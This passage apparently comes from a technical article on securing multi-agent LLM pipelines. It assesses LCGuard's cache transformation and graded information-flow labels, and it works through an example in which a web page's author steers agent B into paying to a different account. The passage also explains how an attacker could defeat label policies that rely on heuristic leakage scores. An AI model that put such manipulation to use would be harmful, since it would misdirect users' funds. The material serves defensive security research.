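In a chain of four agents running Qwen3-4B, the share of successful reconstructions fell from 87.1% to 21.6%, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.780 to 0.710. Adding random noise to the cache did worse on both measures, with 33.2% of reconstructions succeeding and a helpfulness score of 0.285. The reconstruction rates are for the decoders that Asif and colleagues trained, and a stronger decoder might recover more.

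LCGuard addresses what an observer can learn from the cache, whereas protecting the account number requires limiting what the page's author can change. An altered cache could hide every word of the page and still cause B to use the second account. Asif and colleagues train the transformation to keep whatever helps with the task, and it may treat a false statement about the invoice as helpful. Making the cache completely independent of the page would protect the account number too, but then the memo couldn't describe the purchase. The altered entries of the page and of A's notes therefore keep the label U.

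### Labels with a number attached

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones, which would record how much information an output carries about each labelled input. It suggests determining this either by changing or removing inputs and observing the effect on the agent's actions, or by understanding enough of the model's internal mechanism to track labels through a simpler substitute. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) has a coarser scheme for programs that call language models, which sorts the calls into five levels, from those that block their input completely to those that preserve it word for word.

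Graded labels need a different combining rule, which adds their bit counts, because two answers that each carry up to 3 bits from the same page may together carry 6. The total can be capped at the number of bits the attacker could put in. In the payment example, all the entries from position 6 onwards depend on the same four tokens, so together they carry at most 69 bits from one reading of the page, however many entries there are.

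That limit gives little protection when B writes an account number freely, since 69 bits are more than enough to choose all eight digits. If B may answer only "euros" or "dollars", the answer can be correctly labelled 1 bit, because the format guarantees that limit for every page. A score from GIF or from attention weights gives no such guarantee. If a policy relied on such a score to accept "less than 1 bit", an attacker would only have to find a page for which the score is wrong.
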